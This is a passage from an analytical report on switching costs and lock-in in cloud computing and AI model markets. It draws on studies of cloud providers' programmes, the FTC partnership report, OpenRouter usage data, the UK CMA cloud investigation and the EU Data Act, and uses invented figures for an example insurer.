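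The Designer example is the study's best evidence of lock-in, because the restriction was a technical requirement in Microsoft's own documentation. Many of the other examples show only that a provider made its own products convenient to use together. Luitse is suitably careful, writing that platforms "attempt" to exercise power or "arguably" do so, but gives less weight to what customers gain. A firm with no machine learning specialists gives up little freedom by using a drag-and-drop tool if it could not have built the model any other way.

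### How a provider draws firms in

Suppose four engineers start a firm that sells fraud-detection software to insurers. The cloud companies' programmes would reach them at several points.

They would probably start with free credits, which they can spend only on one provider's cloud. Van der Vlist and colleagues found that all three companies ran programmes for AI start-ups that combined credits with training and technical advice. Credits work like the low opening price in the switching-cost models. To use invented figures again, if the start-up receives 100,000 in credits and uses 8,000 a month, it pays nothing for about a year. Over the next two years it would pay 192,000. If moving cost 40,000, a rival would have to be about 21% cheaper to win it over.

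A rival provider could also offer credits to cover the cost of switching, so three competing programmes are ambiguous evidence of lock-in. Van der Vlist and colleagues conclude that the programmes create lock-in, but their sources describe the offers, not what start-ups did when the credits ran out.

The engineers then choose their development kits, the ready-made code through which their program uses the cloud. Code they write with Neuron, the kit for Amazon's chips, is of little use on Google's. They can limit the loss by keeping most of their code in a framework that every large cloud supports, such as PyTorch, and using the provider's own kit only where it makes a big difference to speed or cost.

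Amazon also offers courses and certificates, and it has sold a musical keyboard, DeepComposer, for learning about machine learning. Van der Vlist and colleagues quote the media scholar Marcus Burkhardt, who observed that such material both educates and recruits users. An engineer with an Amazon certificate can still learn Azure, but a start-up has to pay for that training, and it will find it easier to hire people who know the cloud it already uses.

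Once the software works, the start-up can sell it through the provider's marketplace, an online shop where business customers buy and install other firms' products. In June 2023 van der Vlist and colleagues counted 39,857 products on Azure's marketplace, 32,987 on Amazon's and 6,387 on Google's. The Azure and Amazon totals were probably swapped, because the study reports 4,080 AI products on Amazon's marketplace as 10.2% of the total and 2,024 on Azure's as 6.1%, and those percentages are correct only if Amazon had the larger total. The researchers counted listings and had no sales figures, and a start-up can list the same product on all three marketplaces.

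Cloud companies rent out the machines on which a start-up's product runs, and they also run the marketplace where it competes for attention, sometimes against the companies' own products. Van der Vlist and colleagues point out that the EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for large digital "gatekeepers", treats cloud computing and online intermediation as separate services, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply both.

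The provider also resells other firms' models. The delivery company DoorDash built a voice assistant on models it reaches through Amazon's Bedrock. The fraud-detection start-up could do the same and get a leading model without signing up with another supplier. Its engineers could then switch models within Bedrock fairly easily, but they would have less reason to leave Amazon for a better one. Resale probably makes customers less dependent on any one model and may make them more attached to the cloud.

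### Investment repaid in cloud spending

The cloud companies go further with the largest AI developers and buy a share of the business. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition and consumer protection agency, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to supply information about their partnerships. The FTC published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report based on internal company documents and public sources. The table gives the publicly reported sums.

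| Partnership | Investment | Cloud spending the developer promised |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to the second $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff call this arrangement "circular spending". Amazon invests in Anthropic, Anthropic spends much of the money on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon gets both the sales and a stake in the company. The sales promised to Google were larger than its investment. One provider wrote internally that its risk was limited because it could resell the machines or use them itself if its partner ran out of money. At least one company said publicly that it negotiated investments and cloud contracts separately, but the documents suggested to FTC staff that several of the companies saw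 the two as linked.

An innocent explanation for the arrangement is that training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing, which a cloud company can supply more cheaply than cash. The AI developers also got discounts, some much larger than the advertised ones. But rival clouds lose the chance to serve very large customers, and smaller AI firms may struggle to get chips. One provider admitted internally in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed graphics processors for short periods.

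The internal documents also revealed details missing from the press releases. At least one partnership effectively required the AI developer to offer models on its partner's cloud that were as good as those on its own API, so it could not release a better model to its direct customers first. One provider received weekly revenue trends and customer updates from its partner. Another saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models could compete.

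Staff had to anonymise or black out much of what they saw, so it is often impossible to tell which company a finding refers to. They did not judge whether anyone had broken the law, and they warned against applying their findings to other partnerships. Ferguson (2025) supported the report only in part, in a *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* that fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined. The report also covers two AI developers with unusual bargaining power, and an insurer or a four-person start-up would sign a very different contract.

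### The partnerships in late 2026

The relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI has changed most. When van der Vlist and colleagues wrote, Azure was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. On 27 April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner, and new OpenAI products go to Azure first unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, but Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, adds that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds by then.

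Investors have become less exclusive too. In February 2026 Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, and by the end of July it had paid the full amount for a stake of about 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, according to the Chinese business reporter 陆 (2026) in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*.

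A customer who changes clouds is much more likely than in 2023 to be able to keep using the same developer's models. All three large clouds sell Claude, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber is promised for Bedrock. The customer may still have to wait for some models, because Azure has first rights to OpenAI's new products.

This weakens one part of the 2024 picture, the exclusive pairing of an AI developer with a cloud. But the developers have since become more dependent on the large clouds. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of Azure services, and in April 2026 Anthropic promised to spend at least $100 billion on Amazon's technology over ten years, 陆 reports. The promises with figures in the FTC's table were for three or four billion dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic can spread their work over several clouds, but they still rent from the same few companies.

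Microsoft also depends more on OpenAI. It took in $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, which 陆 estimates at about 70% of its AI revenue. The total includes OpenAI's revenue-share payments as well as its cloud bills, so it overstates how much computing OpenAI bought. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the figure reached $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. The 2024 studies mostly describe smaller firms relying on the clouds, but a supplier that gets a tenth of its sales from one customer is in a weaker position than those studies suggest.

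All this lowers only one part of the insurer's cost of leaving Azure, the testing of its instructions on a new model. Moving the data and rewriting the code would cost as much as before.

### Use, contracts and reasons

Published documents are most reliable on what a provider offers and on technical requirements such as the one in Microsoft's Designer, but they are poor evidence of what customers use. A marketplace with 30,000 products may make most of its sales from a few hundred of them, and a heavily cross-referenced service may have few customers.

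Contracts are a larger gap in the evidence. Luitse expects the details of control to be hidden in contracts and terms of service, and the parity clause that FTC staff found supports this. Even the FTC's orders covered only the partnerships, so staff could not say how the AI developers' discounts compared with those that other large customers negotiate in private.

A catalogue also cannot show why a customer stays. Amazon's product pages, certificates and marketplace listings would look the same whether the fraud-detection start-up liked the service or could not afford to move.

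## Usage records and migration tests: how easily customers change models

Public records of which models customers run are scarce, and most come from OpenRouter, a company that operates a gateway. A gateway is software that passes an application's requests to any of several models through one interface. After connecting their program to OpenRouter once, developers can change models by editing a name in the request. They pay the model's list price plus a fee, which in late 2025 was 5.5% of the credits they bought. OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure and bill text) that each model handles, and several groups of economists have collected these counts.

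### How quickly a new model wins use

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, recorded the daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025 and examined the arrival of three new ones. Use of each jumped at once and steadied within a few weeks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew use away from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while use of GPT-4o and DeepSeek stayed roughly the same. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro grew without an obvious fall in the use of any competitor.

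This is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. If a large application had joined OpenRouter in the week of a launch, its traffic would have looked like demand for the new model. But the pattern held over a longer period. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended the record to December 2025 and found that new Claude models again mostly replaced old ones, while xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a very large share within a week without noticeably reducing use of its rivals. Grok was free in some coding applications at the time, which must have helped. The ten most-used models of December 2025 handled about 60% of all tokens that month, up from about 30% in September, and none of them had existed in February.

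*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) has the longest record, with weekly figures from February 2024 to October 2026 reconstructed from archived copies of OpenRouter's pages. It follows 62 "frontier" model versions, meaning those in the top tenth for capability at release. Measured from four weeks after launch, the typical frontier version lost half its share of the platform's revenue in 12 weeks and three quarters in 20, and kept about 4% after a year.

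Zhang and colleagues attribute about four fifths of the lost share to newer versions from other developers and only a tenth to a third to the developer's own successors. Fradkin, by contrast, found that new Claude models mainly replaced older ones. Most of the difference comes from measuring shares in a fast-growing market. Revenue on the platform rose about twelvefold during a typical version's first year, so a version could lose nine tenths of its share and still earn nearly as much as before. Among the versions still on sale after a year, median revenue was only 8% lower. A collapsing share is therefore weak evidence that customers left and better evidence that new work goes to new models. Zhang and colleagues also found that the decline happens inside individual applications, which give newer models a growing part of their traffic.

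The speed depends heavily on the job, as their figures for some of the twelve kinds of use show.

| Use | Weeks for a frontier version's share of that use to halve |
|---|---|
| Programming | 9 |
| Science | 15 |
| Finance | 19 |
| Legal | 22 |
| Role-play | 29 |
| Health | 38 |
| Translation | No decline in the first year |

The proposed explanation is that a version's share of a use should fall at the rate θ × (1 − *s*) × *g*, where θ is how strongly buyers respond to a more capable model, *s* is the version's average share of that use, and *g* is how fast the capability of the models in that use is growing. θ is about 3.0 for programming and 0.5 for trivia. The predicted rates match the measured ones well on average, but the formula predicts a steady decline for translation that did not occur. An insurer sorting claims is probably closer to the legal and finance rows than to programming,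 so it has less reason to switch to each new release.

### How many models a customer uses

Fradkin also looked at four popular applications, two for programming and two for chatting with fictional characters, and found that each used a mix of models. But a programming tool such as Cline lets each user pick a model, so a mix there may only mean that different programmers prefer different models.

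Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by using records from Microsoft Azure, which show how much each business customer used each model from July 2023 to June 2025. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about a quarter to about half. Most firms using several models still sent more than 90% of their traffic to one of them, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation.

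The Azure figures could overstate or understate how many firms use models from more than one developer. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure in that period came from OpenAI, so a firm with two models was often using two from the same developer. But a firm that used one model on Azure and Claude through Amazon would count as using only one. The figures are still the best evidence here on ordinary companies, and they suggest that many firms have tried a second model but few depend on it.

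### Who stays, and why

For *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed OpenRouter's internal records, covering more than 100 trillion tokens. They saw the time, model, length and cost of each request, but not its text. To study loyalty, they grouped users by the month they first used a model and counted how many returned in each later month.

Most groups of users shrank quickly, and the exceptions were people who adopted a model around its launch. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using it in the fifth month. Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "Glass Slipper" effect. In their account, some customers have a job that no model can do until a new one is released. They build their systems around that model and then have little reason to rebuild them.

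The 40% figure is solid, but the explanation is less certain. Early adopters may be heavier users than later arrivals, and people whose model still suits the job best would stay even if switching were easy. The records end in November 2025, so nobody who started after June had reached a fifth month, and comparisons with later groups cover shorter periods. Some groups of DeepSeek users shrank and then grew again, apparently because people tried alternatives and returned, which would be odd if trying alternatives were difficult. The team works at OpenRouter and at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in it, and OpenRouter's business depends on customers wanting access to many models.

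Price seems to explain little of the loyalty. Aubakirova and colleagues compared all the models on the platform and found that those priced 10% lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7% more. This comparison mixes price with quality, since better models cost more. Demirer and colleagues avoided this by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices, and found that a host lost about 11% of its traffic when its price was 10% higher. Even that is a mild response, given that the models are identical and customers reach them through a single interface. Part of it comes from OpenRouter's software, which picks a host for customers who have no preference.

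Participants at a workshop on the economics of AI were also surprised that old models kept their users on a platform where switching models is so easy. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* gives three possible reasons: testing a replacement is expensive, the application has grown around the old model, or the models are different. Only the first two are switching costs, and token counts cannot distinguish them from the third.

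### Gateway users and large companies

People who use a gateway have already done much of the work that makes switching easy. They chose OpenRouter, and pay its fee, partly because they want to be able to change models. Large companies with negotiated contracts are mostly absent from the data. Zhang and colleagues accept that the buyers in their data are the most sensitive to price and capability, and expect companies with carefully tested systems to move more slowly. They also point out an opposite bias, because the data leave out users of consumer products such as ChatGPT, which usually move everyone to a new model on release day.

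This makes OpenRouter useful for the narrower question of how customers behave when changing models takes almost no technical work. They try new models within weeks, but a sizeable minority stay with old ones for months.

Figures on larger companies show much less movement between developers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11% of enterprise teams changed model provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already had. The figures appear to come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. In the same set of figures, Anthropic's share of enterprise spending rose most, from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%.

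Market shares can move that far even when only one team in nine changes provider. A supplier whose share falls from 50% to 27% still sells more than before if the market has grown by more than 85%, and Menlo estimated that company spending on model APIs more than doubled in the first half of 2025 alone. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* interprets the figures as customers adding Anthropic without dropping OpenAI.

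The Azure records are consistent with this. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of Azure customers using each of the two most popular older models fell steeply. These firms could change models quickly when the new one came from the same developer, under the same contract and security approval. It is still unclear from the 11% figure how many of the other 89% wanted to leave.

### What an application has to redo

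Usage records do not include any assessment of the answers, so they cannot show how much quality an application loses when it changes models. Measuring that loss requires a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the insurer has 500 past claims with known categories. Its current model sorts 470 of them correctly. The new model sorts 445 correctly with the same instructions and 465 after a week of rewriting them. The insurer still has to decide whether the remaining gap of five claims is real or due to chance.

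The insurer probably can't tell which model is more accurate. If the old model was right on 20 claims that the new one got wrong, and the new one was right on 15 that the old one got wrong, a gap of five is well within what chance would produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one percentage point between these two models, the insurer would need about 5,500 labelled claims. If one point matters, most of the cost of moving instructions is labelling. A firm that keeps a large, up-to-date test set can therefore change models cheaply, while a firm that wrote its instructions by trial and error and kept no test set has to build one first.

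Search indexes have a different problem, because each embedding model has its own way of turning passages into numbers. One may use 1,024 numbers for each passage and another 1,536, and even when the lengths match, the same numbers mean different things.

The insurer can fix this by converting every passage again, which is often cheaper than it sounds. A million passages of 400 tokens contain 400 million tokens, so converting them costs 40 at an assumed price of 0.10 per million tokens. The harder part is keeping two indexes running during the changeover and checking that the new one finds the right clauses. The insurer does not need to convert anything if it changes only its language model, because a separate model converts the passages. It is more likely to lose access to that model when it leaves a cloud provider. The work grows if the provider's storage service holds the only clean copy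 of the text.

A model that a customer has tuned on its own examples is harder to move to another provider. If the underlying model is closed, the customer can use the tuned version only through the original provider. The customer still owns its examples and can use them to tune another model, but it has to pay for the training and repeat the tests. Tuning an open-weight model and downloading the result avoids this.

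Switching is harder when a model has to operate other software, because providers use different formats for describing a tool to the model and for the model's request to use it. A gateway can translate between formats, but it can't ensure that the new model chooses the right tool as often as the old one did, so the insurer has to test this as well. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical study of how model providers might disadvantage the firms that build on them, predicts that gateways will lower switching costs over time but that lock-in will persist where a product depends on one model's special features, its training service or the length of text it can read at once.

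At least one study has directly measured the cost of moving a long conversation to a new provider. Providers keep a processed copy of text they have recently received, called a cache, and charge much less when a customer sends the same text again. A conversation that moves to a new provider loses this discount. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) reports a test that sent identical conversation histories to a DeepSeek model that had them cached and to a Qwen model that did not, twenty times at each of three lengths. The first request to Qwen cost about 13 times as much as the cached request to DeepSeek at 10,000 tokens, and about 26 times as much at 200,000.

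These multiples greatly overstate the cost of switching. Qwen's charge was still 44 to 47% below DeepSeek's uncached price for the same text, and Qwen cached the text too, so later requests were also discounted. The customer pays the extra once per conversation. This hardly matters for an insurer that handles each claim in a short, separate request. It matters more for an agent with thousands of long conversations open at once, and a sensible customer would let those finish with the old provider and start new ones with the new provider.

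### Whether coding agents make migration cheap

Coding agents, which write, run and correct code, are good at jobs like rewriting the calls to a model, but code is a small part of the cost of changing models. In the insurer's invented table, it accounts for 10,000 of the 60,000 total. If an agent removed that cost, the discount needed on the model part of the bill over two years would fall from 12.5% to about 10.4%. If it also halved the 30,000 cost of rewriting and testing instructions, the total would fall to 35,000 and the discount to about 7.3%. That halving seems possible, because an agent can try hundreds of wordings overnight, but only if somebody has already labelled the test claims. The cost of the security review would not change.

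Coding tools have become easier to leave. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how OpenAI's Codex can find the past sessions saved by Anthropic's Claude Code, convert them to its own format and offer to translate the user's settings. Two other agents, OpenCode and OpenHands, read some of Claude Code's add-on files directly. Vendors write importers to win customers from each other. But a programmer's sessions and settings are much smaller than an insurer's claims system, so these importers are weak evidence of how easily an agent could move such a system.

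On OpenRouter, programming was also where new models took over fastest. One likely reason is that programmers can easily test a new model by checking whether its code passes their tests. Coding agents would make switching this fast in other work only where the firm has an equally clear test.

### Falling prices mostly reward customers who move

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimated that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. Prices of the most capable models showed no steady decline, partly because models that reason at length before answering cost far more. Demirer and colleagues estimated that the lowest price of a model as good as the original GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years.

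The price of an individual model rarely changes. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year on OpenRouter, but nearly all of that decline came from new models arriving at lower prices. Sellers changed a model's list price in only 3.5% of weeks. Two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, became more expensive after customers had adopted them, as switching-cost theory predicts. The average price customers paid fell by only 17% a year, because many of them spent the savings on better models.

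A customer that stays with its old model gets almost none of the price decline. Suppose the insurer pays 20,000 a month for its model, and a year later an equally good one costs 71% less. Changing models would save 14,200 a month, which would cover the 60,000 cost of the change in a little over four months. The insurer would recover its costs sooner by upgrading to a cheaper model from the same provider, because it could skip the security review and the training. That may explain much of the gap between the 66% of teams that upgraded and the 11% that left their provider.

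The widest price gap is between open-weight and closed models. In Demirer and colleagues' data, open-weight models cost 87% less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores. Yet closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, according to research cited in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, although open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance. The paper treats this as evidence of switching costs, but OpenRouter customers can switch by changing the model's name in a request. Reliability, speed, brand, privacy concerns and the remaining performance gap are better explanations there.

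By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American developers had fallen to 23% of OpenRouter's tokens. Use of these models was still rising, but use of others rose much faster. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were some months behind the best closed ones in late 2026, but that is close enough for many jobs. Token counts exaggerate the shift in spending, because cheap models attract bulk work. Estimates of the open-weight share also vary. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that it stayed below 30% in 2025, but elsewhere in the same paper they report 45% for August.

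### The gateway as a new dependence

In August 2026 the payments company Stripe announced an agreement to buy OpenRouter for an undisclosed price. SiliconANGLE's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal* (2026) lists press estimates from just over $7 billion to more than $8 billion, and Fortune (2026) notes that OpenRouter had raised money only months earlier at a reported valuation of $1.3 billion. OpenRouter said it was processing more than 10 trillion tokens a day. By October it was processing 164 trillion a week, about 23 trillion a day.

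The high price Stripe is paying for OpenRouter suggests that customers can't easily leave the service. An application that uses a gateway depends less on any one model and more on the gateway, which handles its billing, records its use and, if the customer allows it, decides where each request goes. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* calls it a "control point" with influence over which providers get work. Stripe also processes payments for companies that sell models, so its customers will include both sellers and users of models. Constellation Research's *Stripe buys OpenRouter* reports that OpenRouter has promised to run independently and to route requests in the user's interest.

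The risk to customers looks modest for now. OpenRouter charges the providers' list prices plus a fee, so a customer that distrusts it can open accounts directly with two or three providers, or run gateway software such as LiteLLM on its own machines. The customer would then have to replace OpenRouter's billing and usage records and negotiate its own contracts. This is a small job for a start-up that calls one or two models, but a larger one for a company whose departments rely on forty.

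## Competition inquiries and surveys: how easily customers leave a cloud

Leaving the cloud that holds a company's data, code and access rules is a bigger job than changing models, and token counts do not record it. Competition authorities can find out more because they can order companies to hand over documents and data. In a UK market investigation, a cloud provider that refuses risks a fine. Investigators can see profits, private discounts and customer numbers that providers do not publish. They can also question customers and rivals.

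Competition inquiries cover ordinary companies with negotiated contracts, which OpenRouter's records mostly miss. But the providers and their rivals both have a stake in the result, and each argues for its own interests in its submissions. The investigators publish market shares as ranges and remove customers' names, so outsiders cannot check much of the analysis. An inquiry also takes years, so its findings can be out of date for AI products, which change within months.

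### The UK investigation

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, began a study of cloud services in October 2022. It was mainly concerned about egress fees, technical obstacles to using several clouds, and discounts for customers who commit to a minimum spend. A year later it referred the market to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which has stronger powers to intervene. The timetable on the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* page lists provisional findings in January 2025 and a final decision on 31 July.

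According to the summary of that decision, the CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), UK customers spent £10.5 billion on infrastructure and platform services in 2024, and this spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. The market shares in the table cover the UK and the European Economic Area together.

| Provider | Infrastructure services, 2024 | Platform services, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
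| Microsoft | 30–40%, up since 2020 | 20–30%, up slightly |
| Amazon | 30–40%, down since 2020 | 10–20%, stable |
| Google | 5–10%, up since 2020 | 5–10%, up since 2020 |

IBM and Oracle have smaller shares than Google and offer fewer services. Many software firms sell platform services, but they have to run them on somebody's infrastructure, so the CMA does not think they put much pressure on the infrastructure providers.

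According to the CMA, "less than 1% of customers switch provider each year." More customers use two or more clouds at once. These are mainly large customers, and even they usually spend most of their money with one provider. Spending nearly tripled in four years, and so much of that work was new that market shares still changed, as they did for models.

A low switching rate does not prove lock-in, because customers may stay when they are happy. The CMA had other reasons to suspect it. Microsoft and Amazon had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for several years, and many customers thought that moving was not worth the cost. But the CMA also found that very large providers have lower average costs, which can produce high returns too. Lock-in is probably part of the explanation, but the published summary does not show how large a part.

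The decision also calculates that UK customers would overpay by £500 million a year if prices were 5% higher than in a competitive market (£10.5 billion minus £10.5 billion ÷ 1.05). The CMA offers this as an illustration and did not measure a 5% overcharge. Prices of different services had moved in different directions, and customers praised the providers for quality and innovation.

### Why customers stay

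The CMA said technical and commercial barriers make it hard for customers to leave a cloud. Each cloud has its own features and interfaces, so customers cannot easily compare services, swap one for another or connect them. Staff know one provider's tools, data takes time to travel between clouds, and providers do not explain well enough how to get around these problems.

Egress fees were the main commercial barrier. The CMA concluded that they discourage switching and multi-homing, especially among smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data. It cleared the minimum-spend discounts that had worried Ofcom, because rival providers could match them and still make a profit. It also found that free credits were not harming competition, though it thought they might if they became larger.

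For *Appendix O*, the CMA asked large UK customers whether they had switched clouds or considered it, and what problems they had met or expected. Only a few of those who had switched or considered it mentioned egress fees as a problem. One customer said the fees had never exceeded 0.5% of its monthly bill and that the real burden of switching was time and effort. Another said the fees were not among its top five considerations, and possibly not in its top ten. The research firm Jigsaw, which interviewed customers for the CMA, also heard about technical problems more often than fees.

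Others disagreed. A large government department said switching brought "significant egress charges," and a company moving from Google to Amazon said the fees affected which data it moved. The CMA defends its finding by arguing that a company may rule out a move because of the engineering work before pricing the data transfer, when the fees might still have stopped it if the engineering had been easy. That is plausible, but it also means that a customer's not mentioning fees isn't evidence for either side.

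The insurer's table suggests why opinions differ. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the insurer has 50 terabytes of claims and photographs and pays 0.08 per gigabyte to take them out. The fee is 4,000, so abolishing it would cut the cost of leaving from 250,000 to 246,000 and the discount the insurer needs over two years from 26.0% to 25.6%. A company that copies two terabytes from one cloud to another every day would pay 58,400 a year at the same price. One of Jigsaw's interviewees said its egress costs from running two clouds together were "10 times higher" than the cost of a switch. Another bought Amazon's own backup service, although it lacked some features the customer wanted, because sending the data to another supplier would have cost too much.

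For most customers, egress fees are probably a small obstacle to leaving and a larger one to using two clouds closely together. The CMA collected these accounts before the providers made data transfers free for customers who leave. That change should have made the fees matter even less for switching, but at least one departing customer still seemed to be paying the ordinary charges.

The customers that answered the CMA directly were large companies, and some may have hoped that complaining would bring lower prices. The CMA was inclined to give more weight to those that had switched or considered it, because they were likely to know more. Some customers' views changed. One was broadly satisfied at first but later told the CMA that its provider had become tougher, offering terms that rewarded growth and created more lock-in. Another had not found egress fees a problem until it needed to keep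 large amounts of data synchronised between two data stores.

### Microsoft's software licences

Microsoft also sells Windows Server, the database SQL Server and other software that companies run on whichever cloud they use. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charges Amazon and Google more for this software than it charges its own Azure customers. Amazon and Google then have to absorb the difference or charge their own customers more. In most cases, customers cannot use licences they already own on Amazon's or Google's cloud, and Microsoft does not supply some products to those clouds.

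Customers use some of these products much more on Azure than on the other two clouds. Companies that like Microsoft's software may also like its cloud, but the CMA thought the difference was too large for that to explain fully. Its estimates of Amazon's and Google's profit margins were consistent with Microsoft partly shutting them out, although it accepted that it could not settle the question from margins alone.

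This kind of lock-in begins with software used outside the cloud. An insurer that has run its office on Windows and SQL Server for twenty years has a reason to choose Azure before it considers AI, and it then runs its claims sorter on Azure with its other systems.

Microsoft and Amazon both rejected the CMA's July 2025 decision, according to IT Pro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*. Microsoft complained that the CMA had ignored fast, AI-driven change and left out Google, which was growing quickly. Amazon called the proposed intervention unwarranted and said competition was strong across the IT industry. Amazon's argument depends on how often customers would go back to running their own machines. The CMA reported that customers saw advantages in the cloud over doing so, so for many of them the option of going back puts little pressure on cloud providers.

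### Voluntary steps in the UK

The investigators recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status" in cloud services. This status allows the CMA to write binding rules for a firm with entrenched power in a digital market. In March 2026 the board accepted voluntary steps on the cloud for now. The table summarises the main steps set out in the CMA's *Actions on Cloud and Business Software* (2026).

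| Obstacle | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for taking data to a new provider | None for 180 days (previously 60), for a customer leaving Azure or just one of its services | None for 180 days (previously 90) |
| Fees for moving data between clouds in regular use | No more than cost, now including Microsoft's premium network | No more than cost |
| Direct links between data centres | To Amazon by summer 2026 and Google by early 2027 | To Google first, then Microsoft by summer 2026, with a free tier |
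| Rivals' requests for better connections | A new process | Existing routes, which Amazon will keep open |

These promises on fees apply to UK customers. Both companies agreed to put them into contracts, so a customer can insist on them, but the CMA cannot fine a company that fails to keep them. Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) described the changes as a response to the issues the CMA had raised. The Stack reported that Amazon's lawyer Andrew DeVore called the talks "both productive and transparent."

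Smaller competitors were less pleased. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo, said in IT Pro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* that voluntary arrangements would have no "real impact." The Open Cloud Coalition, a lobby group whose members include Google and Civo, wanted quick action if Microsoft and Amazon broke their promises. Both critics would gain from tougher rules on the two companies, but the board also wrote that the effect on customers "remains to be seen" and that managing applications across clouds was still too hard.

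The CMA's board reviewed progress on 16 October 2026. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by then both companies had dropped the fees for leaving, connected their data centres directly to rivals' and set up ways to request better links. The CMA now wants them to make it easier to manage logins and permissions across clouds and to move systems between providers. It plans another update in spring 2027. Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) adds that a full investigation of the cloud market is still possible. In November the CMA sent out a questionnaire on how developers handle access control and how easily they can switch, with answers due on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026).

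The October priorities match the insurer's table better than the original steps did, because removing egress fees saves the insurer a few thousand, while rewriting code for another provider's runtime, access and monitoring services costs it 90,000. Neither the review nor the March paper gives a new switching rate, so it is not yet clear whether the 1% rate has changed.

Microsoft made no material progress on its licences, so the CMA began a separate investigation of its business software in May. By June, 25 organisations had written in support of giving Microsoft strategic market status there, according to Adshead's *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses* (2026). In October the CMA proposed this status, which would cover Windows, Office, databases, server software and security tools. It would first examine the licence terms for rival clouds and whether customers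 can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft replied that all its products, including Copilot, are open and work with other companies' products. Comments have closed, and the legal deadline for a final decision is 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026).

### The EU's switching rules

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied to cloud services since 12 September 2025, gives customers a legal right to switch providers. A provider may require no more than two months' notice and must then normally complete the move within 30 days. If that is technically impossible, it can take up to seven months but must explain why. Customers can extend the period once, and after it ends they have at least another 30 days to retrieve their data.

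Until 12 January 2027, providers may charge a departing customer only what the switch costs them, and after that date they may charge nothing for it. A customer that keeps using two clouds may still have to pay for moving data between them, but only at cost. Early termination penalties do not count as switching charges, so the insurer would still owe the 40,000 left on its minimum-spend contract. GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) points out that the January deadline deals with only one part of a migration.

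The Act requires providers of basic infrastructure to take reasonable steps to help customers get comparable results from a new provider. Providers of platform and software services have lighter technical duties, mainly to offer open interfaces and to export data in a common machine-readable format. Amazon has published a register of the formats in which customers can export data from its more than 200 services. The register helps customers plan a move, but someone still has to write the code that loads the exported data into another provider's service.

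Biglaiser and colleagues warn that a ban on egress fees may lead providers to raise other switching costs. The duty to provide open interfaces limits this, but it will probably be harder to enforce than the ban, because regulators can check a price list much more easily than they can check whether a new feature is incompatible with a rival's for good reason.

### The Digital Markets Act

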